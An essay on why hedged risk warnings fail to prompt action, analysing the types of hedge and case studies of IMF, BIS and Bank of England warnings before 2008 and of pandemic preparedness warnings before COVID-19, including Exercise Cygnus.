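# Why hedged AI risk warnings fail to reach decision makers

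## What a hedged risk warning is

A risk warning is a message telling a particular reader that a harm may come and that something could be done about it. Governments, central banks, scientific panels and companies publish such warnings all the time, but many never reach a person who acts. Scholars of conflict and intelligence use the term warning-response gap for the delay between a warning and action on it, or for the absence of any action. Financial authorities warned of dangers before the crisis of 2008, and pandemic preparedness bodies did so before COVID-19. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for decades that advanced systems could do harm on a very large scale, and AI developers now publish risk assessments of their own models. A common complaint is that such documents are hedged with phrases like "could" or "cannot be ruled out", and that readers set them aside as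 a result.

Whether hedging makes warnings fail is harder to establish than the complaint suggests. A warning, as used here, tells a particular reader that something bad may happen and what would make it less likely. Suppose an old dam stands above a small town. Wet ground at the foot of the dam is a sign, but it helps no one until an engineer notices it. "The dam has a one in ten chance of failing this winter" is a forecast, which gives an event and a likelihood but isn't addressed to anyone in particular. "Lower the reservoir by three metres" is a recommendation, which someone could follow without knowing the reason. The engineer gives a warning by writing to the water authority that the dam may fail this winter and that lowering the reservoir would make failure less likely.

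Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a book for intelligence analysts, sets a stricter test. A message is a warning only if it has reached the policymaker and the policymaker has recognised it as one. By that test, an unread report on a website is not a warning. Grabo is right that publishing is not enough, but under this definition a warning can never fail to arrive. It is more useful to call the message a warning once its author sends it, and to treat delivery as a step that can go wrong.

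Intelligence services also distinguish tactical warnings, about the time, target or perpetrator of an imminent event, from strategic warnings, about the emergence of a major threat (Ikani, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Warnings about financial crises, pandemics and advanced AI are mostly strategic. They can seldom include a date, so some vagueness is unavoidable.

### What a hedge can weaken

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "could" or "in some circumstances". The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term to linguistics in 1972 for expressions like "sort of", which blur the edges of a category. Later writers extended it to cover how firmly speakers commit themselves to a claim. In their survey *Hedging*, Markkanen and Schröder describe a distinction that Prince, Frader and Bosk drew from the way physicians talk to one another. "His feet were sort of blue" changes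 the claim about the feet, while "I think his feet were blue" only lowers the speaker's commitment to it. Markkanen and Schröder doubt that this distinction is much use to analysts, since speakers use both kinds of hedge to make a statement easier to accept. It matters more to someone who has to respond to a warning, because a milder danger calls for a different response than a less certain author.

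If the engineer were sure of everything, the warning might read, "Water is eroding the core of the dam, which will fail this winter and flood 400 homes; lower the reservoir now." A hedge can apply to five parts of that sentence. One is severity, meaning how much harm the event would cause if it happened.

| Part weakened | Invented example | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "The dam may fail this winter." | How likely failure is |
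| Severity | "A failure this winter would affect some properties." | Whether to expect wet cellars or 400 ruined homes |
| Timing | "The dam will fail at some point." | Whether to find the money this year |
| Cause | "The dam will fail this winter, possibly through erosion." | What to repair, and whose job the repair is |
| Action | "The authority may wish to consider lowering the reservoir." | Whether the engineer wants it done |

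A single sentence can contain all five kinds of hedge: "Issues possibly relating to the dam could at some point affect some properties, and the authority may wish to consider its options."

The five hedges probably weaken a warning by different amounts. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated how certain about 2,200 scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts sounded, and marked which aspects of each finding the wording left in doubt. Doubt about probability, or about what people should do next, went with a sharp drop in overall certainty, while doubt about a quantity or the size of an effect went with only a small one. If that carries over to warnings, "may wish to consider" weakens a warning much more than "roughly 400 homes" does. It may not carry over, since the annotators were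 judging research findings and had no decision to make.

In the same study, the number of hedges in a finding correlated with its certainty rating at r = 0.55, which accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation. A sentence calling for more research into whether a link is causal expresses uncertainty without using any word from the standard lists of hedges. A tally of "may" and "could" in a risk report will therefore miss much of the hedging.

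### Unlikely, or unknown

Probability is how likely an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. People often confuse the two, which can make a warning misleading.

Suppose two dams each have a one in a hundred chance of failing this winter. Engineers have watched thousands of dams like the first for decades, and about one in a hundred fails each winter. Nobody has ever inspected the second. Its engineer thinks there is a nine in ten chance that it is sound and will hold, and a one in ten chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would give it a one in ten chance of failing. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An inspection would barely change the estimate for the first dam, but it would move the estimate for the second to either zero or one in ten. The water authority should therefore pay to inspect the second dam, while for the first it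 only has to decide whether a one in a hundred risk is acceptable.

The engineer could accurately write of either dam that failure this winter "cannot be ruled out". The phrase would also be accurate for a dam with a 90 per cent chance of collapse, since taken literally it excludes only a probability of zero. An author may use it to mean "we looked hard and the chance is tiny" or "we have not been able to look". A reader who assumes the first meaning will file away the letter about the uninspected dam without acting, though inspecting that dam would have told the authority most. Ordinary probability words have a milder form of this problem, since experts and lay readers put different numbers on "likely".

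A warning can justify action even when confidence is low. *Connecting Warning with Decision and Action* (Scolobig, Potter and colleagues, 2022), a review of weather warnings, advises warners to show how confident they are. It adds that cheap "no regrets" steps can be worth taking while confidence is low, because they prepare for more expensive measures or make them unnecessary.

### Why honest authors hedge

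The legitimate reason to hedge a warning is that the author is uncertain. If an engineer thinks a dam has a one in a hundred chance of failing each winter, writing "the dam will fail this winter" would be a lie, and the prediction would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

Other reasons for hedging have less to do with the risk itself. Markkanen and Schröder list fear of being proved wrong, since a writer who said "may" can reply that the claim was tentative. They also list politeness, especially towards strangers and superiors, and suggest that people do less self-protective hedging when they feel secure in front of their audience. This is a problem for warnings, which junior people often address to senior ones. Committees add to the pressure to hedge, since the sentence that every member will sign tends to be the weakest one proposed. According to the summary of Grabo's book, accurate and timely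 warning has most often come from a minority view that somehow reached decision makers, not from a majority consensus.

*Do Warnings Work?*, from the University of Bath, argues that a warning moves some responsibility onto its recipients, who may never have asked for it and may see the warning as an attempt to deflect accountability. Fear of blame can also produce more warnings. Scolobig and colleagues report that false alarms in Italy increased after prosecutors put scientists and officials on trial over what they had told the public before the L'Aquila earthquake. A hedged warning protects an author who fears blame whether or not the harm comes, because the author mentioned the harm but said only that it "may" happen.

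An official who reads that a system "could lead to serious harm" cannot tell whether the author hedged because the evidence was weak or because the author was nervous.

### From warning to action

There are six steps from a warning to a response: someone sends it, and the right person receives it, understands it, believes it, accepts or assigns responsibility for it, and acts. Real cases do not always follow that order, and people sometimes return to earlier steps.

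How people first respond to a warning is well studied for floods, storms and chemical spills. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of several decades of studies, reports that people almost always delay after an alert while they check with family and neighbours and work out whether the message applies to them. Researchers call this milling, and it happens whatever the hazard, channel or source. People act sooner and better when an alert covers five topics: what to do, by when, where, the hazard and its effects, and who is speaking. A hedge about action, timing or severity makes one of these topics less clear.

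Even professionals may not understand a warning they receive. Argentina's weather service gave several decision makers the same written warning and asked each, working alone, to draw the affected area on a map. Scolobig and colleagues reproduce the maps, which show that no two decision makers interpreted the text the same way.

The literature is divided on how admitting uncertainty affects whether people believe a warning. The National Academies review passes on advice to state facts "authoritatively, confidently, and with certainty" even when the warner has doubts about them. That is defensible for a tornado, since people have minutes to act and a needless trip to the basement does little harm. It is poor advice for a financial regulator or an AI developer, whose readers have months to ask questions and will remember the false confidence. The same review notes that people may discount a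 source they suspect of withholding part of the truth. Scolobig and colleagues also cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which people were more likely to take precautions when forecasts of unlikely but severe weather included the uncertainty.

Officials differ from the public in the later steps. A rising river is already a householder's problem, but it may not be an official's, and the official has to justify spending other people's money and answer for it if the flood never comes. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, points out that officials hear warnings from every side, typically tied to requests for more spending, and have learned to look for the interest behind a claim. They therefore have to trust the warner's motives as well as believe the facts. Ikani adds two conditions that are not needed in studies of householders. The warning must arrive while there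 is still time to do much about it, and decision makers must understand that it is their responsibility to consider a response.

Officials can consider a response to a warning without preventing the harm. Ikani counts the American warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success because the US government accepted them, although the invasion went ahead. An official who weighs a warning and rejects it on the merits has also responded, unlike one who never gets round to weighing it.

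### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that hedged wording stops warnings from being used. Meyer comes close to this claim in finding that warnings of conflict are too often "rather vague or hedged". It also fits the view in Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019) that a warning is an attempt to persuade. Hedging could plausibly stop a warning at several steps. A vague sentence is hard to understand and easy to disbelieve, and if it names no action, nobody knows who is responsible for responding.

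But plain warnings fail too. Borer, Twining and Burkett argue in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. If they are right, clearer wording would not have helped. Decision makers can also have incentives not to act on a warning they believe. In Ikani's account, Israeli leaders received warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but were reluctant to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might itself encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

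A warning can also fail for three reasons that apply even without a hedge. The recipient may lack the powers to act or have no workable option. Each agency may assume the warning is another's responsibility. Or the warning may be one of forty the recipient gets that week, with nothing to show that it is the one that matters.

Hindsight is a different kind of rival explanation, because it casts doubt on whether there was any failure that needs explaining. After a disaster, investigators search the files and find the memo that predicted it, but nobody looks for the equally emphatic memos about disasters that never happened. Meyer found that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. The record is also skewed the other way, since a warning that prompts effective action can later look like a false alarm.

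If hedged wording is the main reason warnings fail, the same recipient should respond to blunt warnings more often than to hedged ones of equal merit. If the main reason is powers, ownership or incentives, rewording the warning should change very little. These causes can also combine. An official who does not want to act can cite the "may" as the reason, and the hedge will then appear in the file as the cause of a decision the official had already made on other grounds.

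## Financial warnings before the 2008 crisis

In August 2007 the markets in which banks sold on their loans seized up. Thirteen months later the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, lending froze around the world, and governments faced the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Several public bodies had already published descriptions of much of the danger. Some warnings were vague and a few were blunt, so the episode gives some idea of whether blunter wording would have helped. Much of the testimony comes from people who gave the warnings and had reputations to protect.

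### Risks in the chapters, good news in the headlines

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is responsible for warning them of dangers. The fullest account of how it did this before the crisis is *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. The evaluators, who work independently of IMF management, read both internal and published papers. Because the IMF had not predicted the crisis, they asked whether its staff had spotted the weaknesses that led to it and had told members about them clearly.

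The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, published twice a year, covers banks and markets. Between 2004 and 2007 it warned that easy credit was pushing asset prices higher than was justified, that risk was moving from banks to other investors, and that complex instruments bought with borrowed money might become hard to sell. The evaluators credited it with identifying many of the risks that later materialised, but found that the warnings came "in general terms, without an assessment of the scale of the problems", in reports that were optimistic overall.

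The IMF's assessments remained optimistic up to the start of the crisis. In April 2004 it described the outlook for the world economy as "among the rosiest" in a decade. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, it said the world was enjoying an "extraordinary purple patch". A year later its Global Financial Stability Report raised the possibility of a "disorderly correction" in some markets, but also called the foundations of global financial stability "strong". In August 2007, the month the markets seized up, IMF managers still described the global outlook as "very favorable".

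A headline message is the overall conclusion that most readers take away in place of the details. The evaluators checked what readers had taken away by interviewing IMF staff and officials in member countries. Most remembered that the IMF had warned about trade imbalances and inflation, not about banks. This is the best evidence from the episode that presentation can keep a warning from reaching readers.

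The IMF example is weaker evidence that hedging caused warnings to fail. In a written reply, IMF staff argued that they had cited many of the vulnerabilities but had "incorrectly judged their systemic importance". If that is right, the headline honestly stated a mistaken belief, and removing the hedges would only have stated it more confidently. The staff also blamed missing data, since bank supervisors were reluctant to share what they knew about the largest institutions.

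Some people inside the IMF were more worried than its published message suggested. In spring 2005 one member of its Executive Board, which represents the member countries, said that staff were describing "the calm before the storm" and called for urgent action to avert a crash. Many Board members and a majority of the staff reviewers doubted a 2006 claim that financial innovation had made banks "more resilient". An internal paper outlined what a system-wide crisis might look like, but nobody took it further. Staff have acknowledged that the Board's public summaries are designed to convey consensus.

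The IMF was franker with emerging economies than with rich countries. After the crises of the 1990s it set up a regular exercise to identify vulnerable emerging economies. The round based on September 2007 data gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. Rich countries were exempt, and some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform a rich country's government that it was on the list. In 2009 staff ran a version for rich countries using data available in 2006. It identified the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risks, but staff had designed it knowing how the crisis had unfolded. The US government also turned down repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 for an IMF review of its financial sector. The evaluators regret this but are not sure a review would have found much,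 since reviews of other rich countries were reassuring.

IMF staff repeatedly gave a clear, prominent warning that America's large external deficit could end in a sudden fall of the dollar. Governments took it seriously, and in 2006 and 2007 China, the euro area, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States held a formal consultation about it, the first of its kind. Their response is a point in favour of clear wording, but the warning was about the wrong event. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. A second consultation, on the financial sector, never took place because too few of the countries concerned supported it.

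### Rajan's speech

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told the Federal Reserve's conference for central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that financial innovation could under certain conditions leave countries more exposed to turmoil. Most of the audience credited innovation with spreading risk safely. Rajan said that low interest rates and rising incentives to take risks were driving asset prices away from their underlying value. Firms outside the banking system were managing more and more of the world's savings, and trade in credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default, was growing exponentially. If confidence failed, he warned, banks might stop lending to one another, and a full liquidity crisis would follow. Roughly this happened two years later.

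Rajan asked supervisors to be more vigilant and central banks to watch for shortages of cash. He concluded in the speech that "we should be prepared for the low probability but highly costly downturn."

The IMF posted the speech on its website and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but the warning changed neither the IMF's work programme nor its flagship reports. When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that colleagues had considered the danger improbable because they thought financial markets were inherently stable. Some said that other parts of the IMF did not want the chief economist leading on financial issues. The evaluators themselves saw "a lack of clarity on whose responsibility it was to follow up".

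Rajan's closing sentence may have made the warning easier to set aside. It gives both a likelihood and a severity, which most warnings of the period did not, and together they are a reason to prepare. But colleagues who already thought a crisis improbable could agree with "low probability" and change nothing. The phrase could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, which call for very different amounts of preparation.

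I doubt that a number alone would have rescued it, though.

In *Monetary policy*, Otmar Issing (2024), a former member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, recalls that the overwhelming majority thought Rajan's speech was wrong, not just exaggerated. Alan Greenspan, the widely admired chairman of the Federal Reserve, had argued in 2002 that the new instruments Rajan warned about made the system more resilient. People understood Rajan's warning, but most did not believe it.

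### The trillion-dollar estimate

In April 2008 the IMF finally estimated the scale of the problem, writing in its Global Financial Stability Report that some large institutions might be insolvent and that financial sector losses could reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some rich countries called the estimate alarmist.

By the summer, the IMF's managers were saying publicly that the United States had avoided a hard landing and that the worst was over, although many of their staff remained worried. Lehman Brothers failed in September. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office does not claim that the criticism caused the softer tone, which may have had other causes.

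Unlike the earlier warnings, the figure drew attention, but its authors suffered for it. An official who watched the reaction would have learned that a general remark about "vulnerabilities" was safer to write. The estimate came eight months after the markets seized up, so it can't show whether a plain figure would have worked in 2006.

### Warnings from Basel

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel serves central banks, whose senior officials meet there regularly. William White, who ran its monetary and economic department, and the economist Claudio Borio thought those officials were watching the wrong numbers. They argued that a long period of low inflation makes investors feel safe enough to borrow more and take bigger risks, so a dangerous credit boom can build up while inflation looks healthy. Borio was already making this argument at a BIS conference in March 2003.

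White (2025), in *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview*, describes giving central bankers this warning for more than a decade, in internal papers and in the BIS annual report. The BIS also recommended that they "lean" against credit booms with tighter regulation and higher interest rates, so that less bad debt would be left when the bust came. The warning was well worded, with an explanation and a recommended action, and it went to people who could take that action. White recalls "very, very little" positive response.

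Central bankers had reasons for rejecting calls to restrain asset booms. Greenspan argued that markets had dispersed the risk. At the 2005 conference where Rajan spoke, Alan Blinder and Ricardo Reis argued that central banks could let bubbles burst and repair the damage afterwards. The collapse of technology shares in 2000–02 had destroyed about $8 trillion of wealth, yet the recession that followed was tiny and no sizeable bank failed. A further objection was that interest rates were the wrong tool. A central bank that uses them to control inflation can't also use them to control asset prices, and raising them enough to stop a boom would put too many people out of work.

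The 2008 crisis discredited the first two objections, but the third is still disputed. Issing reports that almost every study he knows of finds that tighter monetary policy would not have prevented the crisis and would have done too much harm to growth and employment. He thinks those studies consider only sharp rises in interest rates, and that small early rises, together with public statements about the danger, might have made heavy borrowing less profitable before the boom took hold. He also thinks the cost of acting has to be weighed against the cost of the collapse. Issing was speaking at an event in Borio's honour, but he had not fully endorsed the BIS view in 2003, when he argued that low inflation does not by itself cause instability.

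Central bankers considered the BIS warning and wrongly rejected it on the merits. Part of the difficulty was timing. White compares the financial system to an overinflated balloon that will certainly burst, though nobody can say where. The crisis did not surprise him, but he was surprised that Lehman Brothers was at its centre. A central banker who followed the advice from the mid-1990s would have spent over ten years before the crash trying to restrain booms, and bearing the economic cost. White still says that "the big one" lies ahead. He may be right, but a warning that stays the same for thirty years doesn't help readers decide what to do this year.

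### The Bank of England's figures

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2006) put numbers on its warnings. It identified six weak points in the British financial system and estimated how much the major British banks would lose over three years in a severe scenario for each. It expressed these losses as a share of the banks' Tier 1 capital, the core buffer that absorbs losses, which totalled about £160 billion.

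| Severe scenario | Loss as a share of Tier 1 capital | In money |
|---|---|---|
| Investors suddenly demand much more for bearing risk | 5–15% | £8–24 billion |
| Global trade imbalances unwind abruptly | 15–35% | £24–56 billion |
| Company borrowers deteriorate worldwide | 15–30% | £24–48 billion |
| British households struggle to repay debt | 10–20% | £16–32 billion |
| One or more giant international banks get into trouble | 10–30% | £16–48 billion |
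| The main payments messaging service fails for two weeks | Up to 15% | Up to £24 billion |
| Several of these happen together | 30–40% | £48–64 billion |

Staff estimated the harm, but their estimates were too low to alarm anyone. Staff measured losses against the profits that banks would otherwise have earned. The major banks had made about £40 billion in profit in 2005, which comes to £120 billion over three years at the same rate. A bank director could reasonably conclude that the industry would stay in profit overall even in the worst case, although staff pointed out that the combined losses could exceed a single year's profits and eat into capital.

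The estimates also left out much of what went wrong. Staff said their models did not properly cover markets drying up, or the way problems in banks and the wider economy worsen each other. The journalist Conway, in *The Moment The Bank of England Predicted The Financial Crisis*, recalls a briefing before publication at which officials repeatedly pointed to one chart. It showed that in early 2001 British banks had lent customers no more than customers had deposited, but by the end of 2005 they had lent £500 billion more than deposits. The banks relied on the markets for the difference, and when those markets closed, the mortgage lender Northern Rock failed.

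Conway complains that the Bank delivered this message too quietly. But Conway published the £500 billion figure in the *Telegraph* at the time, so the message did reach a national newspaper.

The Bank gave likelihoods only in words. Staff sorted the scenarios into "low", "slight" and "remote", and put most of the severe ones in the last group. They wrote that "far and away the most likely outcome" was that none of the six would happen. That was a fair thing to say about the near term in July 2006, and it is also the sentence a busy reader would remember. They also wrote that the six weak points "could, in improbable but plausible circumstances, generate risks to the UK financial system", which stacks several hedges and is much weaker than a warning that banks could lose money.

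The recommendations had a similar problem. Staff wrote that actions "might usefully be taken by both the private and official sectors", and most of the actions they listed were improvements to stress tests, in which a bank works out how it would cope with a disaster. They wrote several times that further work "is needed", often without saying who should do it or by when. In their main list, they did not ask banks to hold more capital or borrow less from the markets.

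The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007) went to the printers on 23 April 2007, less than four months before the markets seized up. It opened with "The UK financial system remains highly resilient." But Bank staff treated the trouble in American sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, as a warning for bigger markets. They explained that banks which made loans in order to sell them could be stuck with the loans if buyers vanished, much as happened that August. They also called a sudden rise in the price of risk, followed by company defaults, an "increasingly likely" scenario. They gave no starting figure, so a reader couldn't tell whether the probability had risen from one in a thousand to one in five hundred or from one in ten to one in five.

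The loss estimates had hardly changed. Most single scenarios would cost banks between 10 and 25 per cent of Tier 1 capital, and a severe global slowdown would cost them 30 to 40 per cent. The largest estimated loss in the 2007 report was 30 to 50 per cent, from a severe flu pandemic.

### The bankers who agreed

John Gieve was the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability from 2006 to 2009. In *Seven Lessons From The Last Three Years* (2009), he describes presenting the findings of these reports to bank chief executives in London and New York. Most did not dispute the findings and thought some kind of correction inevitable, but they were confident that their own risk systems and hedges would protect them. In Gieve's words, the systems were "preparing them for a shower not for a hurricane". Many of the models used a single year of data, and few used more than ten, so the calm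 years made a severe crisis look almost impossible. One finance director later described 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row, which would essentially never happen if the model were sound.

If Gieve's account is accurate, hedged wording did not stop these readers from acting. The right people heard the warning explained in person, understood it and believed most of it. But Gieve delivered the warning himself, so the account is convenient for him. It also leaves out the Bank's part in the chief executives' confidence. They were taking comfort from the Bank's 2006 report, in which staff had written that firms' "ability to manage risk has improved markedly in recent years".

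They also had a commercial reason not to act. Gieve quotes Chuck Prince, then head of the American bank Citi, who said that while the music was playing you had to "get up and dance". A bank that pulled back early would lose business to its rivals and might be taken over by one. The investment banks that did best in 2007 were those that reacted fastest once trouble started, not those that had pulled back well in advance. Ignoring an early warning and getting out later was therefore a sensible plan for a single bank, but it can't work for every bank at once.

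The Bank's staff had foreseen this too. In 2006 they wrote that many firms might already think some assets were overpriced, but that a firm acting on this view while its competitors did not could lose profits and market share. Although this explained why their warning would fail, the staff still asked the same firms to improve their stress tests.

In a speech to the City of London in June 2009, Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, said that warnings are unlikely to work when they ask people to give up behaviour that "seems to them highly profitable" (King 2009, *Monetary policy developments*). The Bank had gained powers to wind up failing banks that year, but otherwise it could only issue warnings. King compared it to a church whose congregation comes for weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between, and he doubted that the Bank could do its job if it could only "issue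 sermons or organise burials".

King was right that the government left the Bank with a general role in financial stability but no legal powers to carry it out when it moved bank supervision to the Financial Services Authority. The Bank did control interest rates, and Conway faults it for not using them. King answered that using them to restrain the banks would have meant deliberately raising unemployment. But his comparison of the Bank's warnings to sermons leaves out how mild the warnings were. King and Gieve both sat on the board whose collective judgement the 2006 and 2007 reports expressed, and the Bank could have opened those reports with a less reassuring sentence without anyone's permission.

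### Nobody's job

In November 2008 the Queen asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The British Academy held a forum on the question, and Besley and Hennessy (2009) gave its answer in a letter to the Queen, *The Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. They blamed mainly a failure of "the collective imagination of many bright people". The economist Hodgson (2009, *Letter to the Queen*) thought this explanation inadequate and organised a rival letter.

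The first letter contains a better explanation than its conclusion, which blames a failure of imagination. Each authority seemed to be doing its own job well, but the dangers added up across the whole system, over which "no single authority had jurisdiction". In a later letter, Besley and Hennessy quoted a more pointed version, in which the regulator had spent much of the decade on how firms treated customers, the Bank had "pared back its financial stability wing", and the Treasury had failed to bring it all together. Bank staff had imagined six disasters in 2006 and estimated the cost of each, so imagination was not really what was missing there.

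### What the warnings lacked

| Part of a warning | The closest anyone came | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Low", "slight" and "remote" (Bank of England) | Numbers, or any definition of the words |
| Severity | Losses of 30–40% of Tier 1 capital (Bank of England) | The effect of markets closing |
| Timing | A three-year horizon (Bank of England) | A sign, agreed in advance, that the danger had grown too great |
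| Action | Lean against credit booms (BIS) | Agreement that this would work |
| Owner | A regulator for individual banks | Anyone responsible for the system as a whole |
| Reply | Private agreement from chief executives | Any duty to act or explain |

Numerical probabilities would have made the IMF's misjudgement easier to challenge, but they would not have corrected it, because staff who believed the system was sound would have written down a very small number. The Board member who foresaw trouble could have asked why the chance was one in a hundred and not one in five, whereas the word "remote" left little to dispute.

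Nobody could honestly have given a date for the crisis, but people could have agreed on a measure and a level at which someone would have to act. The gap between loans and deposits, shown in Conway's chart, was an obvious candidate. It grew from nothing to £500 billion in five years, and nobody had set such a level for it.

A gloomier headline would probably have helped at the IMF, where readers missed the warnings beneath the cheerful one. But IMF staff saw a danger that authors who felt obliged to stress risks would put a "pro-forma recitation of risks" in every report. False alarms would then multiply, and readers would pay less attention.

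Better wording would have made the least difference to the chief executives, because they already agreed with the Bank of England and would have lost money by acting alone. Getting them to act required an authority that could make every bank hold back at once, or at least a rule that they explain publicly why they were not holding back. The House of Commons Treasury Committee later proposed to fill this gap.

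## Pandemic warnings before COVID-19

Most of the financial warnings before 2008 were mild, so it is hard to know how plainer ones would have fared. Public health bodies gave much plainer warnings in the years before COVID-19. An international board told every government that the world could not cope with a severe pandemic. The British and American governments ran pandemic exercises and reached much the same conclusion about their own readiness. If hedging is the reason warnings fail, these should have done better than the financial ones.

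### "The world is not prepared"

The plainest warning was the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019), which came out about three months before doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had convened the Board in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to check how ready the world was for health emergencies. Its 15 members were politicians, agency heads and experts. The Board could urge governments to act but had no power to compel them.

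The Board's chairs wrote in the foreword that "the world is not prepared". They described a "very real threat" of a fast-moving, lethal respiratory disease that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world's economy. At the launch, WHO's director-general called the next flu pandemic "a matter of when, not whether" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

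The Board extrapolated its death toll from the 1918 flu, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8 per cent of everyone alive. The same share of today's population would be more than 200 million, so the Board was assuming a disease about a third as deadly, or less. COVID-19 was milder still, with about 22 million excess deaths worldwide. The Board was right about the kind of disaster and, if anything, overestimated its size.

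The Board also asked heads of government to pay for preparedness every year, not only in emergencies, and to appoint a national coordinator with real authority. It asked donors to invest in vaccines and antiviral drugs, and the United Nations to run at least two large exercises, including one simulating the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory germ. It set a measure of progress for each request, due by September 2020. The Board estimated that preparedness would cost most countries one to two dollars per person per year, or $60 million to $120 million for a country of 60 million people.

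This warning is very good by the standards of the Bank of England's reports in 2006 and 2007, but it is weak on likelihood. The Board wrote that the chances of a pandemic were growing without saying what they were, and "when, not whether" is true of any disaster over a long enough period. The Board could have given a rough figure. There were five flu pandemics in the century from 1918, and one of them killed tens of millions, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year for a pandemic on that scale. A minister expecting to spend four years in office therefore faced a chance of about 4 per cent that one would happen in that time. That figure might have persuaded some ministers to pay for preparations and others to leave them to their successors, but it would have given them all a basis for deciding.

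Nobody could have carried out the whole list by January 2020. The Board had allowed a year, and some requests depended on meetings that had not yet taken place, such as the World Health Assembly at which WHO's members were to agree to pay more. Countries therefore met the virus in roughly the state the Board had described. Only a third of them had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, the treaty on diseases that cross borders. No country had fully funded its national plan for health emergencies. WHO had used up its emergency fund on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a World Bank scheme meant to pay out early in an outbreak had thresholds too high to work.

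### Panic and neglect

Four months is too short a time to judge whether any warning worked. But the message was not new, as the director-general said at the launch. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had reviewed the recommendations that expert panels made after the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic, and found many of them "poorly implemented, or not implemented at all". The G7 had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build up their defences, but had never checked whether it was doing so.

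The Board called this a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily while a disease frightens them and lose interest once the danger passes. The American response to Ebola followed this pattern. Congress voted $5.4 billion in emergency money, and Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* reports that some of it went to a little-known office that prepares for future outbreaks. The same office ran the 2019 exercise described below, whose main findings included a lack of money.

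The 2009 flu pandemic killed 457 people in Britain by the official count and did less damage than an ordinary flu season. Officials who had lived through it, or who remembered the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, had some reason to discount the next warning.

Countries that had recently had a frightening outbreak of their own did better. In 2015, South Korea had a large hospital outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus. It contained a second potential outbreak in 2018, and by 2020 it could trace and isolate far more people than Britain could. South Korean officials had read much the same international warnings as everyone else, but they had also seen a lethal virus spread through their own hospitals, which was much more persuasive.

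### Exercise Cygnus

Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, from ministers to prison staff, working from their usual offices by email and telephone. The exercise opened in the seventh week of an imagined pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine that had not yet arrived. Ministers met in simulated sessions of COBR, the government's emergency committee, where they had to make decisions such as how to bury the dead.

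Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) states plainly that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to defunct organisations. Others existed only in the memories of people who had worked on the 2009 pandemic and were leaving. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. The agency completed the report in July 2017, but the government did not publish it until after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

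The recommendations were much softer than the findings. The report said that "consideration should be given to" reviewing the national flu strategy and to several other things. In the introduction, a director of the agency suggested that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons to see whether any further action was needed. The report stated plainly that the country was not ready, but it hedged on the action needed, so readers did not learn who had to do what, or by when.

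It did not stop the government from accepting the recommendations, all 22 of them. It set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry them out, with a deadline of early 2018. How far it got depends on whom one asks. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus*, officials have "taken forward" actions on all 22. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that only eight were complete by June 2020. Both can be true, since one can take an action forward for years without finishing it. Scotland seems to have done better, with eight still incomplete when COVID-19 arrived, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*

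Baroness Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, described the follow-up in the inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*. The ministerial subcommittee overseeing the work met in February 2017 and never again. In April 2018 two ministers wrote to its members that there was "more to do" and promised an update in early 2019. The Readiness Board then went a year without meeting. Its members agreed in late 2019 that it needed new energy, and they next met on 23 January 2020.

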